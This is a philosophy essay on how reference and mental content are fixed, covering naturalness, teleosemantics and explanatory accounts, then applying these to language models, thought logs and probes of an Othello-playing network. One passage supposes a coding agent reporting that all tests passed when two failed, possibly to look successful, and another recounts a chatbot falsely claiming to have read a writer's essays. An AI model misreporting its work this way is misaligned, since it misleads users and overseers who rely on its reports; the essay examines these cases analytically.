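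Fit and naturalness can conflict. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, gives the example of simultaneity. People used to believe that whether two events are simultaneous doesn't depend on the observer, but according to relativity it does. We could interpret these earlier speakers as saying something true about some contrived relation. But it seems better to say that they were talking about simultaneity and had a false belief about it. Lewis's theory predicts this if the contrived relation is unnatural enough.

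Lewis was also answering Putnam, who had argued that we can reinterpret the words of almost any consistent theory so that the theory comes out true. If someone proposed a further constraint on reference, Putnam would treat it as one more sentence to reinterpret. Lewis replied that this misunderstands the constraint, which requires that the things our words refer to actually be natural. Reinterpreting "natural" to make the sentence "our words refer to natural things" true doesn't satisfy that constraint.

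To compare two schemes, we need a measure of naturalness. Lewis suggested measuring a property's naturalness by the length of its shortest definition in terms of the perfectly natural properties, which he expected physics to discover. In a simple version that Williams describes, we count the connectives in the shortest definition of the property that a scheme assigns to each word, then add up the counts.

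Suppose that, in the toy system, being hot and being red are perfectly natural, and that we can name the three objects without using any connectives. The original scheme assigns these two properties to *F* and *G*, so it needs no connectives. The permuted scheme assigns hot* and red*. The definition of hot* needs a clause for each object, such as "it is the lamp and the kettle is hot". Each of the three clauses contains an "and", and two "or"s join them, which makes five connectives. Red* needs another five, so the permuted scheme needs 10.

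Naturalness also separates the two functions for "water", which charity and deduction could not do, because the property of being H₂O or XYZ takes an extra "or" to define. But it doesn't help with "Jonah", since Jonah and Samues are both men and neither is a more natural referent than the other.

The measure is hard to apply to ordinary words. Williams doubts that anyone has a clear idea of how to define shoes in terms of microphysics. The measure also has the odd consequence that what ancient Roman words refer to depends on how far the candidates are from charge and mass, properties no Roman knew about. Chalmers finds the general idea interesting but sees little reason to accept its most externalist versions, in which factors largely independent of our minds fix what we think about.

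A defender of Lewis can say that if the theory correctly predicts what words refer to in a wide range of languages, that is a good reason to accept it. People defend theories in other subjects this way, but here we check the predictions against our ordinary judgements about reference. If we include naturalness in the theory because it makes the predictions match those judgements, it can't also give us an independent reason to trust them.

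### Queference

Shamik Dasgupta challenged realists about naturalness in 2018, and in a May 2025 draft he develops the challenge using a rival feature, quaturalness. We can think of quaturalness as standing to naturalness roughly as grue stands to green. Use and naturalness together fix reference, while use and quaturalness together fix another relation, queference. If "+" refers to addition, it may quefer to quaddition.

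The two standards are evenly matched in the toy system. If we take hot* and red* as basic, we need five connectives to define hot. A thing is hot if it is the kettle and the lamp is hot*, or it is the lamp and the radio is hot*, or it is the radio and the kettle is hot*.

| Properties we take as basic | Cost of the original scheme | Cost of the permuted scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Hot and red | 0 | 10 |
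| Hot* and red* | 10 | 0 |

The same is true of arithmetic. Quaddition looks contrived because we define it as addition with an exception. We could instead start with quaddition and a partner operation that gives 5 when both numbers are below 57 and their ordinary sum otherwise. We would then have to define addition as the operation that matches quaddition when both numbers are below 57 and matches the partner otherwise.

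Even if Lewis is entirely right about what reference is, we still don't know whether the woman should care about reference or queference. She should answer "125" if reference sets the standard of correctness for her sums, and "5" if queference does. We need a further claim to connect one of these relations with correctness.

Dasgupta moves from here to pragmatism, on which our practices and purposes explain which relation sets the standard. Goodman had similarly said that we should expect unexamined emeralds to be green rather than grue because people have long made predictions with the word "green" but not with "grue". A pragmatist can also object to an operation that gives 5 for 68 and 57, since a builder who needs 125 nails and has boxes of 68 and 57 would buy nails she doesn't need if she used it. The permuted schemes make no practical difference of this kind, so a pragmatist can only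 say that they are awkward to use.

Realists hold instead that reference objectively sets the standard of correctness, whatever anyone's purposes are. They then have to accept an objective fact about value as well as an objective difference in naturalness. According to *Realism and the Value of Explanation* (2023), Dasgupta argues that no acceptable account explains why natural properties deserve special value.

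### Sider's defence of naturalness

Theodore Sider, a realist about natural properties, agrees that such realism requires naturalness to be objectively valuable. In *Dasgupta's Detonation* (2022), he calls the rival to reference "shmeference" and asks when the existence of such a rival would make our own standard less than objective.

Suppose two people argue about whether a drink made with sour apple liqueur is a martini because it comes in a V-shaped glass. Perhaps the drink counts as one in English. The question still doesn't seem objective, because we could easily have used "martini" more strictly, and the word would have served the same purpose equally well. Now suppose that Mars has exactly one atom of lithium, and define lithium-minus as all lithium except that atom. "There is lithium on Mars" would be false if "lithium" meant lithium-minus, but whether there is lithium on Mars is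 still objective. Sider explains this by saying that lithium-minus is a much less natural meaning, and that a sentence fails to be objective only if its truth value would change under another meaning that serves the same purpose and is equally natural.

He applies this to the claim that scientists ought to look for laws, meaning simple generalizations about natural properties. If we replace "ought" with "ought*", a counterpart defined in terms of quaturalness, then scientists ought* to look for generalizations about things like grue. But ought* is much less natural than ought, so its existence doesn't make the original claim less objective. By the same reasoning, queference doesn't make claims about reference less objective.

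One can copy this defence too by defining objective* in terms of quaturalness. Sider grants this but answers that the two networks of concepts still differ, because only ours is natural. He wants to show that someone who already believes in natural properties can reasonably remain unconvinced by Dasgupta's argument, though he doesn't expect to persuade Dasgupta.

The defence achieves that, but it offers no answer to someone who asks why naturalness should matter. That person may be asking for too much, though. Sider imagines a society of counter-inductivists, who become more confident with each black raven they see that the next one won't be black. When their predictions fail, they only become more confident that the next one will succeed. We have no argument for induction that they would accept, yet few people conclude from this that learning from experience is just a local custom.

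Sider also claimed in 2011 that thinking in natural terms is valuable in itself. Sass discusses this claim in *Veritism, Naturalness, and Epistemic Significance*, using the example of hydrium. Something is hydrium if it is hydrogen on or before January 1, 2016, or helium after that date. It is now true of some atoms both that they are helium and that they are hydrium, but the belief that they are helium seems better. Sider explains this by saying that an accurate belief has to capture the structure of the world as well as be true. Sass thinks the belief about helium is better because it is more significant, and that significance gets its value from the value of truth. If Sass is right, naturalness can't help us choose between truth and truth*, because its apparent value already depends on the value of truth.

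If Sider is right, we have a reason to use natural concepts, but we still need to connect that reason to interpretation. Williams suggests that charity connects them. Suppose someone explains that a ball fell because it rolled off a table. On a permuted interpretation, her explanation is about the ball's image under the permutation and a contrived version of rolling. This makes her thinking seem needlessly complicated, so the interpretation is uncharitable. The argument is persuasive only to people who already think contrived concepts are worse.

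### Determinate reference can still be parochial

Suppose naturalness does settle that "Boris Johnson" refers to a man and not to a toothbrush. Gamester and Williams argue that this answers only one of two challenges. The argument for radical indeterminacy concerns correctness:

1. A reference scheme is correct, or at least not definitely incorrect, if and only if it meets certain constraints.
2. Any scheme that gives sentences the same truth conditions meets them too.

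The argument for radical parochialism concerns usefulness for a purpose:

1. A reference scheme is adequate if and only if it serves the purposes for which we talk about reference.
2. Any scheme that gives sentences the same truth conditions serves them too.

Lewis resists the argument for indeterminacy by adding a constraint that permuted schemes do not meet. A parochialist can accept this constraint, because reference* holds just as definitely between the name and the toothbrush.

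Field had made this point about causal theories in 1975. As Williams explains, we can say that one event causes* a second if the first is the image of an event that causes the second, and then use causation* to define reference*. Field concluded that our choice of reference over reference* is at root a convention, like driving on the left. Williams replies that some conventions are better than others. A country could have everyone change sides of the road at midday, but a single stopped watch might then cause chaos. Reference may likewise be the better choice because it is simpler, as long as its simplicity doesn't merely reflect what humans find easy.

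Field thought parochialism about reference was harmless, because physicists could have used the word "force" for force multiplied by kinetic energy and rewritten their laws to match. Gamester and Williams answer with a more extreme example. A region of space has a shadow-mass of one kilogram if something with a mass of one kilogram was there exactly five minutes earlier. Physicists could use shadow-mass and similar shadows of other properties to predict how things move. But it surely isn't just a fact about us that physics describes mass rather than shadow-mass. Gamester and Williams think it would be just as surprising if our interest in reference were merely parochial.

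Whether a permuted scheme is good enough depends on why we talk about reference. If we only want to predict what people will do, it is. If we also want to explain their behavior, it may not be. A complete list of physical facts would let us predict each fact but would explain none of them, whereas a few simple laws might explain them. If simpler theories explain better, and aren't just easier for us to use, we have a reason to prefer the simpler scheme.

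Gamester and Williams give a firmer reply, based on the purpose of stating people's reasons. Suppose Sally eats a sandwich because she believes it is delicious. On a permuted interpretation, she eats it because she believes that its image is the image of something delicious. The two beliefs have the same truth condition, but only the sandwich's being delicious is a reason to eat it. Such differences also arise without a permutation. A sandwich's being delicious is a reason to eat it, but its being either delicious, or delicious and poisonous, is not, even though each condition holds exactly when the other does.

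This plausible view of reasons gives us grounds to prefer reference to reference*. The Permutes could reply that they care about reasons*, and that the permuted interpretation does better by that standard. Gamester and Williams answer that they are interested in prediction, explanation and reasons for their own sake, and that any inquiry has to start somewhere. They are less sure about saying the same of reference, since an interest in reference for its own sake might be "merely fetishistic".

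### What the frog's state was selected to do

Teleosemantics takes its standard from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why natural selection preserved hearts. Teleosemanticists such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander use such functions to explain what inner states are about. This approach has the advantage of allowing for error. A belief can be false, just as a heart can fail to pump, whereas spots mean measles only if the patient has measles.

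The standard test case is a frog that snaps at flies. When a fly goes by, the frog enters a neural state that makes it shoot out its tongue. It will also snap at a BB pellet. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the neural state means.

| What is passing | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small dark moving thing" | "Fly or pellet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An edible fly | True | True | True | True |
| A small edible beetle | False | True | True | False |
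| A poisonous fly | True | False | True | True |
| A pellet | False | False | True | True |

Millikan looks at the systems that use the state. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive when there was food in front of them, so the state means that there is food there, and the frog is wrong about the pellet. This also explains why the state isn't about the pattern of light on the frog's retina, since the pattern didn't feed the frog's ancestors.

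Neander looks at the system that produces the state, the frog's visual system. Its function is to respond to small, dark, moving things, and scientists explain how it works by describing that response. On this reading, the frog represents the pellet correctly and is just unlucky that it isn't food.

Both accounts appeal to what selection favored, and neither depends on our intuitions about frogs. But they give the same state different truth conditions, and more facts about frog evolution might not settle which are right. Selection favored the response to small dark things because it got frogs fed. To choose between the two contents, we need a reason to prioritize either the systems that use the state or the system that produces it.

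Evolution doesn't support preferring whichever reading makes the frog right most often, because a frog can do better by risking mistakes, as can an animal that runs from every rustle. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, compare a cautious frog, which believes only "fly or pellet" and eats either, with a frog that tries to tell them apart. Suppose a fly is present one time in eight and a pellet five times in eight, and that eating a fly adds 2 units of fitness while eating a pellet removes 80. The cautious frog is never wrong but loses an average of 49.75 units. If the other frog mixes up flies and pellets half the time, it loses only about 24.9, because it leaves half the pellets alone.

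This doesn't tell us how to interpret a frog that treats flies and pellets alike, since the two frogs have different abilities. Roche and Sober therefore treat that as a question about evidence. They use the Akaike Information Criterion, which rewards a hypothesis for fitting the data but penalizes it for each adjustable parameter. A simple hypothesis on which the frog is sometimes wrong can be expected to predict better than a complicated one on which it is always right. The criterion can't exclude a permuted scheme that makes the same predictions with the same number of parameters.

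Teleosemantics also has a starred copy. Let a state have the function* of indicating a thing if it has the function of indicating whatever a permutation maps to that thing. If the permutation maps flies to teapots, a frog's state that has the function of indicating flies has the function* of indicating teapots. Nothing is wrong with this definition, but biologists use functions to explain why animals have their organs, and functions* add nothing to that explanation. The copy is a problem for teleosemantics only if we have no reason to prefer explanations to explanations*.

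### Contents that explain successful behaviour

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) makes explanation the standard for choosing a scheme. On his account, the system must reliably produce some outcome in a range of circumstances, and that outcome must have persisted because of natural selection, learning or its contribution to the organism's survival. The system's inner states must also stand in useful relations to the world, for example by correlating with things in it. The relations that directly explain how the system produces the outcome determine the content of those states.

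For example, some cells in a rat's brain are active when the rat is in particular places, and cells for neighboring places tend to activate each other. If the rat uses these connections to find a short route to food, the match between the connections and the layout explains its success. On Shea's account, the cells then represent those places and how they are arranged. Unlike success semantics, this account also requires a suitable history and an explanation of how the inner states produce the success.

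The frog's internal state correlates with flies, food, small dark things and patterns of light. If we want to explain why frogs get fed, "food" seems to explain this best, because the other things fed frogs only when they came with food. This supports Millikan's reading, but someone who wanted to explain how the frog aims its tongue might choose differently.

Shea's standard also bears on "water". Everything that has quenched anyone's thirst on Earth contained H₂O, and XYZ has never contributed to anybody's success, so we don't need to mention XYZ to explain what people have achieved. But H₂O may not be the best candidate either. Sea water is mostly H₂O, and drinking it makes people ill. "Drinkable liquid" may better explain why drinking keeps people alive. An explanatory standard may therefore favor a scheme other than the commonsense one.

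Shea intended his account for the unconscious processes that cognitive scientists study, not for ordinary beliefs about Jonah or Gödel. It also has starred copies, since we could look for relations that explain* an outcome. As with functions, these copies matter only to someone willing to give up explanation as well.

### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan gives content a different role, arguing that in many theories of vision and movement, the explanation is complete before anyone says what the inner states are about. Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* begins with a system that can add. We describe how it works by matching some of its physical states with numbers and others with their sums. This description is good if it captures how the states cause one another, and Egan sees little point in asking whether the states really represent numbers.

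The same is true of more complicated systems. One process in early vision computes how quickly light intensity changes from point to point in an image, which helps the animal find edges. The theory describes the computation, the mechanism that carries it out, and the fact that such changes usually occur at edges in the animal's normal environment. This already explains why the animal succeeds. When a scientist adds that a state represents an edge, Egan calls this a gloss, an informal description that serves some purpose. The gloss lets us say that the system was right when an edge caused the state and wrong when a shadow did.

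In a comment on the same page, Egan says that a scientist can interpret the frog's state in any of three ways. "Fly" may suit someone studying the frog's place in its environment, "food" someone explaining how the frog survives, and "small dark moving thing" someone explaining how it catches prey. Millikan and Neander could then both be right, because they would be answering different questions.

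A reader objected that describing something as a prey-catching mechanism is already an interpretation, so we can't separate the neutral theory from the gloss. Egan replied that scientists do describe what they want to explain in such terms, but that the explanation itself need not use them. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, see a related tension in Egan's view that the physical states that carry contents are real but that we choose their contents for practical reasons. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, says the gloss, as Egan understands it, is "a way of marketing one's research", and treats Egan's view as a challenge to realists, who think that content doesn't come merely from our interpretations.

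A starred copy is not a problem for Egan, because she claims only that content is a useful description. Some glosses are still better than others. "Teapot" is useless for explaining what frogs do, and once a scientist has chosen a question, the facts about frogs determine which gloss helps to answer it. Her view is therefore parochial about content but not about the mechanism.

It also leaves the commonsense function without a special role in science. Stich points out that on Egan's account, the contents of visual states depend on what they track in the world. Mrs. T's memory loss would therefore not change the contents of her visual states, though it led people to stop saying that she believed McKinley was assassinated. Stich suggests that linguistics, anthropology, evolutionary biology and the history of science may each need a somewhat different notion of reference, and that some may need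 more than one. If so, researchers in each subject could have a good reason to prefer one interpretation function, but not necessarily the same one as researchers in the others.

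## Attributing beliefs and meanings to language models

When a chatbot outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", most users take the sentence to have its ordinary meaning, and some would say that the chatbot believes it. Philosophers disagree about whether the sentence has that meaning and whether the chatbot has that belief. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers then train them further to give answers that people rate highly. Some of the disagreement is about how these networks work, but much of it comes from applying different interpretation functions to the same network.

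### Solving for a model's attitudes

Lewis asked how the physical facts about Karl determine what he believes and desires. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) asks how to work out an AI system's propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, from the computational facts about it and the relevant facts about its environment. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights (the numbers that training adjusts), activations (the temporary values it computes while processing an input), inputs and outputs, and history. Lewis's all-knowing interpreter was imaginary, but researchers can know nearly everything about a network's computation, which makes the task more realistic for AI.

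Chalmers thinks we need to know which propositions a network represents and what attitudes it has toward them, not just which concepts are active. The concepts *kill* and *humans* could be active because the system represents "kill humans" or because it represents "don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, because a system that believes a certain group is often refused loans is very different from one that has this as a goal.

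The long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log would be infinite, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only active judgements, or only the most significant attitudes. Some entries might need new notation, because no sentence in our languages expresses them.

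To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, he allows the log to contain generalized propositional attitudes, which need not be mental states. Even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. This makes it easier to say that a system has attitudes, but not to determine their contents. The thermostat might represent the temperature of the room, or only that of its own metal strip. If someone holds a match near the strip, the thermostat is wrong under the first interpretation but right under the second.

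### Information and use

Chalmers finds two principles behind most theories of mental content. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those in which the system evolved or learned. According to the use principle, a state represents what the resulting processing and behavior are directed at. Evidence that part of a network represents cats could therefore be that it becomes active when the network receives pictures of cats (information) or that amplifying its activity makes the network talk about cats (use).

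He thinks neither principle is enough alone. Information works well for perception but less well for concepts like addition or democracy, and use often leaves the content indeterminate. The two can also conflict. In the frog example, the frog's state correlates with small dark things, but the behavior it causes is directed at food.

A model trained only on text raises a further difficulty because its inputs and outputs are both text. An internal state that occurs when the input mentions cats, and leads to more sentences about cats, might represent cats or just the word "cat". Chalmers calls the question of whether a language model's attitudes are about words or the world "tricky". He thinks such models can represent at least the structure of the world, and that they arguably inherit meanings from the language they use.

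The meanings that the commonsense function assigns also depend on a network's environment. Suppose two companies, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, where the liquid called "water" is XYZ instead of H₂O, train identical networks on everything people wrote before 1750, when nobody could distinguish the two liquids. The texts match letter for letter, so the trained networks are identical. The commonsense function still assigns H₂O to a state of the Earth network and XYZ to the same state of the Twin Earth network, because it depends on the history of the word "water".

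Chalmers suggests including facts about the environment in the interpretation, logging only narrow content, or replacing "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". He thinks the description usually loses little explanatory power. This seems right if we want to predict what the network will do. But the description also applies to any other clear liquid nearby, so using it would replace the commonsense interpretation function with a more convenient one.

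### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes that a system has a quasi-belief that *p* if we can use "an appropriate interpretation scheme" to interpret its behavior as that of something that believes *p*. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers only stipulates a new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. We can say that a chatbot quasi-believes a file is in a certain folder, and predict that it will look there if it quasi-desires to open the file. He thinks chatbots can have quasi-beliefs even though they are inconsistent on some subjects, as long as their behavior has a consistent core.

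One worry is that quasi-beliefs are too easy to attribute. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that we could say ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned people's statements into questions, had a quasi-desire to know more about them. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, likewise argues that interpretationism leads us to attribute mental states to too many artificial systems.

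A stricter standard for interpretation schemes would help. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that interpretationists like Dennett attribute beliefs and desires to a system only when doing so explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact. A few simple rules explain everything ELIZA did, but nobody has such rules for a modern chatbot. Keeling and Street (2026) similarly justify attributing attitudes to the characters chatbots simulate by how efficiently and accurately doing so predicts their behavior.

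With this definition, we can tell when to attribute quasi-beliefs, but not always which ones. A permuted scheme predicts a chatbot's behavior exactly as well as the ordinary scheme. Chalmers could stipulate that the simplest scheme is the appropriate one, since he is introducing a technical term. But someone else could then define quasi-belief* by another scheme, and we would need a reason to keep track of quasi-beliefs rather than quasi-beliefs*. So we still have to choose an interpretation function, even if we set aside whether chatbots really believe things.

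### Would a thought log record facts or choices?

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, raises this problem for thought logging. If several incompatible sets of attitudes fit an agent's behavior and internal organisation equally well, there may be no single sequence of beliefs and desires to recover. The contents of the log would then depend on "prior interpretive choices". This could be serious because people may want to use the log to decide whether to trust the agent.

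Suppose a coding agent reports that all the tests passed, when in fact two failed. Here are three ways to interpret it:

- It believes that all the tests passed, and it wants to be honest.
- It believes that two tests failed, and it wants to look successful.
- It believes that two tests failed and wants to be honest, but it uses "passed" for any test that ran to the end without crashing.

A log could therefore record an honest mistake, a deception or an odd use of a word. As with Davidson's man and his hippopotamus, we can attribute different beliefs if we adjust the meanings to match, and here we can adjust the desires as well. More evidence would help us choose between these interpretations. If the agent quietly repairs the two tests, it probably knew that they had failed. If it also calls such tests "passed" when nobody could be misled, an odd use of the word looks like the better interpretation.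 The contents are indeterminate only if two interpretations would remain equally good given all the facts.

According to the abstract, we must either give up interpretationism or find stricter constraints. Chalmers may be able to do either, because his project also draws on information and on the network's internal mechanisms. He would still have to specify which correlations count.

Another reply is to accept that the log depends on a choice of interpretation scheme and to state that choice in the log, as we state the unit when we measure a table. Two logs that use different schemes could then both be accurate. This works well if the schemes give the same account of what the agent would do in every situation, since a developer could make the same predictions from either log. It works less well if one log contains a deceptive goal and the other doesn't, because whether we blame or trust an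 agent depends on its goals as well as its behavior.

### Contents we cannot express

So far we have assumed that standards developed for people also apply to AI. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever doubt this. In a 2021 book, they tried to generalise the human standards by removing details that apply only to people. Davidson's interpreter, for example, tries to make sense of what speakers perceive and do. For a system that neither perceives nor acts, we might instead look at the data it receives and produces.

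In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever consider replacing the human standards altogether. They argue that these standards are contingent, because names refer through their causal history partly because people care about that history and defer to experts, and people could have behaved differently. So the contents of an AI system might depend on something that plays no such role for humans. For example, what the early language model GPT-3 meant by "snow is white" might depend on how Common Crawl, an archive that supplied much of its training text, extracts and stores web pages.

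The contents themselves may also be alien to us. Suppose people in some community are dying younger, and nobody knows why. An AI system searches a large amount of data and finds a crucial factor, which it traces to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. We may have no word for what these have in common.

We could introduce a word for "whatever makes the system's red light flash", but we would learn no more from it than from pointing at the light. We could give the word the same meaning as the system's state only if we knew what gives the state its meaning. In more extreme cases, the contents of the system's states might have no truth conditions. The commonsense function would then assign nothing to them, as Stich thought might happen with minds built very differently from ours.

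If standards can vary this much, it is unclear what would make one wrong. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because rocks get their contents from the position of their quartz crystals. They reply that a standard has to explain how contents could play their usual roles, such as explaining actions or letting us assess them. They compare this with recessions. A society without money could have a recession if barter slowed down, but not just because everyone needed a haircut.

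This gives us a way to choose between standards without starting from intuitions about names. But Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that contents serve the purposes they do for us because of contingent facts about human beings, such as our perceiving things, tracking objects and exchanging information. Someone who calls our reference scheme parochial can therefore say the same of our idea of what contents are for. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for common ground at a still more general level, but don't show that there will always be any.

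The problem matters in practice because a rule against harming human beings won't work for a system that lacks our concept of harm, unless we can identify the system's closest concept. But Cappelen and Dever describe possibilities, and don't show that any existing system has contents we can't express.

### Whether a chatbot's sentences mean anything

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present the dispute about model outputs as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbots' sentences are meaningful, sentences are meaningful only if someone produces them with an intention to communicate, and chatbots have no such intentions.

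Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the first. In one example, Sita sees a piece of sporting equipment in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." They expect most people to judge that she said something false, although her sentence would be true if "bat" meant the equipment. So her intention seems to determine what "bat" means here.

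They extend this to all words. Any string of letters could have meant almost anything, and the speaker's intentions determine which conventions apply. For example, "boot" could be a British speaker's word for part of a car or a Canadian's word for footwear, depending on what the speaker intends. The intention need not be conscious, as Sita's concept of the animal only has to lead her to use the word.

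Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models fail this test, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. But this is true only of the first step. The network then uses the earlier words to update the vector, so "bat" can have different vectors in passages about caves and cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that any set of vectors has infinitely many interpretations. But the same is true of brain states, and they take for granted that Sita's concept stands for the animal.

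They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A network trained on its texts would plausibly end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. They use this to deny that models preserve the meaning of their training text the way a photocopier preserves the meaning of a book. But Putnam's duplicates are also alike inside, and Putnam concluded that their words still refer, but to different liquids. Someone who accepts the causal theory can say the same about the two networks.

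If the outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why they are so useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that users give the outputs an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, users assume "bat" means the animal because that reading is more likely to teach them something. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) also treats learning from a chatbot as a kind of learning from fiction.

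In a later book, Cappelen and Dever reject the third claim and hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs, desires and intentions. Stone and Stojnić object that the book doesn't explain what a communicative intention would be in such a system. Stone and Stojnić themselves reject the second claim, because people also produce meaningful sentences that don't match their intentions.

In Stone and Stojnić's main example, a doctor points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The doctor doesn't know that two patients have swapped rooms or that his watch has stopped. The nurse gives the medication to the wrong patient at the wrong time, but can fairly claim to have followed the instructions. Similarly, someone who means to say "racket" but says "bat" by a slip of the tongue has still used the word "bat". Stone and Stojnić think a word's identity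 depends on which item the speaker's language system selected and on the history that connects that item to the coining of the word, neither of which requires an intention to use that word.

They add that people who criticise chatbots usually assume that the outputs mean something. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays, it claimed to be reading every word of them, but it had not retrieved them. This claim can be false only if it has meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that it is false only within the pretence, but that seems a roundabout way to describe a simple falsehood.

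Sita's case and the doctor's support different conclusions, and both rely on our judgements about imaginary speakers. Sita's case shows at most that an intention selects one of the meanings a word already has. Without the intention, her sentence would have two possible meanings rather than none. To reach their stronger conclusion, Hattiangadi and Schoubye appeal to Kripke's requirement that people who pick up a name intend to use it as others do. But Kripke's Napoleon example shows that an intention can break a chain of uses, and it is less clear that an unbroken chain requires an intention.

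### What is inside the model

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model's activations, rather than the text it produces, represent the world. They take five conditions from existing theories of representation: internal states should carry information about the world, cause the system's behavior, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five. For example, researchers could work out the state of an Othello board from the activations of a network trained only on lists of moves, and could change the network's next move by altering those activations.

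Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require. They don't consider models' behavior in games decisive, though it suggests that models can plan.

This conclusion is partly compatible with Hattiangadi and Schoubye's. If meaning requires communicative intentions, a model could represent bats internally and still produce meaningless sentences about them. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that a model stores no information about places such as Jackson Heights, only about sequences of tokens. That claim is hard to reconcile with work Goldstein and Levinstein describe, in which researchers recovered the locations of cities and landmarks from the activations of a model trained on text.

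A state may also meet all five conditions for representing something without each condition supporting the same answer about what it represents. In one experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, GPT-3 learned from a few examples to name directions on a grid, and then correctly named directions that the examples had left out. It could also do this when the grid was rotated. This is good evidence that the model had learned how the directions relate to one another. But if the same structure fits both the normal grid and the rotated one, the structure alone doesn't determine which way "north" points.

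### One sentence under three standards

Suppose some children are playing cricket indoors and their bat gets wedged in a window frame. Their mother describes this to a chatbot and asks it for a one-line message to her landlord. The chatbot outputs "A bat is stuck in the window."

The table applies three standards to this sentence. One, from Cappelen and Dever's 2021 book, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote, is that a system can denote the object that is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. The table extends this standard from objects to kinds. It assumes that most of the information linked to "bat" came from the animal, and that the network processed this "bat" as it processes the word in texts about sport.

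| Standard | Truth condition | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's intentions (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | None | Neither true nor false |
| Dominant causal source in training (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) | A flying mammal is stuck in the window | False |
| The word selected and its history (Stone and Stojnić) | A piece of sporting equipment is stuck in the window | True |

The second result looks wrong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise the same problem for names, with the example of a chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score but might be talking about a famous boxer. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a network can keep separate bodies of information for different uses of a word. The dominant source for this use of "bat" would then be sporting equipment, and Cappelen and Dever's standard would give the same result as Stone and Stojnić's.

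We could also ask what the chatbot quasi-believes. If it then suggests loosening the frame with a screwdriver, rather than calling an animal rescue service, the best interpretation is that it quasi-believes a cricket bat is stuck. Someone could accept this and still deny that the chatbot's sentence means anything.

We could study the network to find out which kind of bat its processing was tracking, and so whether the assumption behind the third row is correct. We would still have to choose between the rows. The landlord needs to know whether to send a carpenter, and she can learn from the third reading what she will find in the window. If she wanted to know whether the chatbot had tried to tell her anything, its intentions would matter more.

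## Reading contents from a network's internal states

Researchers can record every number that a network computes, but to find out whether a chatbot took "bat" to mean the animal or the cricket bat, they need a rule that maps activations to contents. Such a rule is an interpretation function or part of one. Researchers usually find such a rule by fitting it to data, but many rules may fit the same data, so they also need a standard for choosing among them.

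### How a probe works

The most common tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used probes on a network they had trained to play legal moves in Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, and flip any opposing discs they trap between two of their own.

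The network's input consisted only of lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares that players can fill and no description of the board. After the network had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

To find out whether the network keeps track of the board, a researcher can take these steps:

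1. Run the network on part of a game and record the activations after one of its layers, which here are 512 numbers.
2. Work out the real position from the moves, and label the activations with the state of each square, such as "D3 is black".
3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the numbers. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each label and chooses the label with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe can combine the numbers in more complicated ways.
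4. Test the classifier on games that it hasn't seen.
5. Change the activations so that the probe reports a different board, let the network carry on, and check whether its next moves are legal on the new board.

The last step is there because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

Li and colleagues' linear probes misclassified at least 20% of the squares, not much better than the error rate of about 27% for linear probes on an untrained network. Their best nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The interventions also worked, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

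### Black and white, or mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler code in the same network by relabeling discs as "mine" if they belonged to the current player and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent.

| Labels | Method | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Guess the square's most common state at that move | 61.8% |
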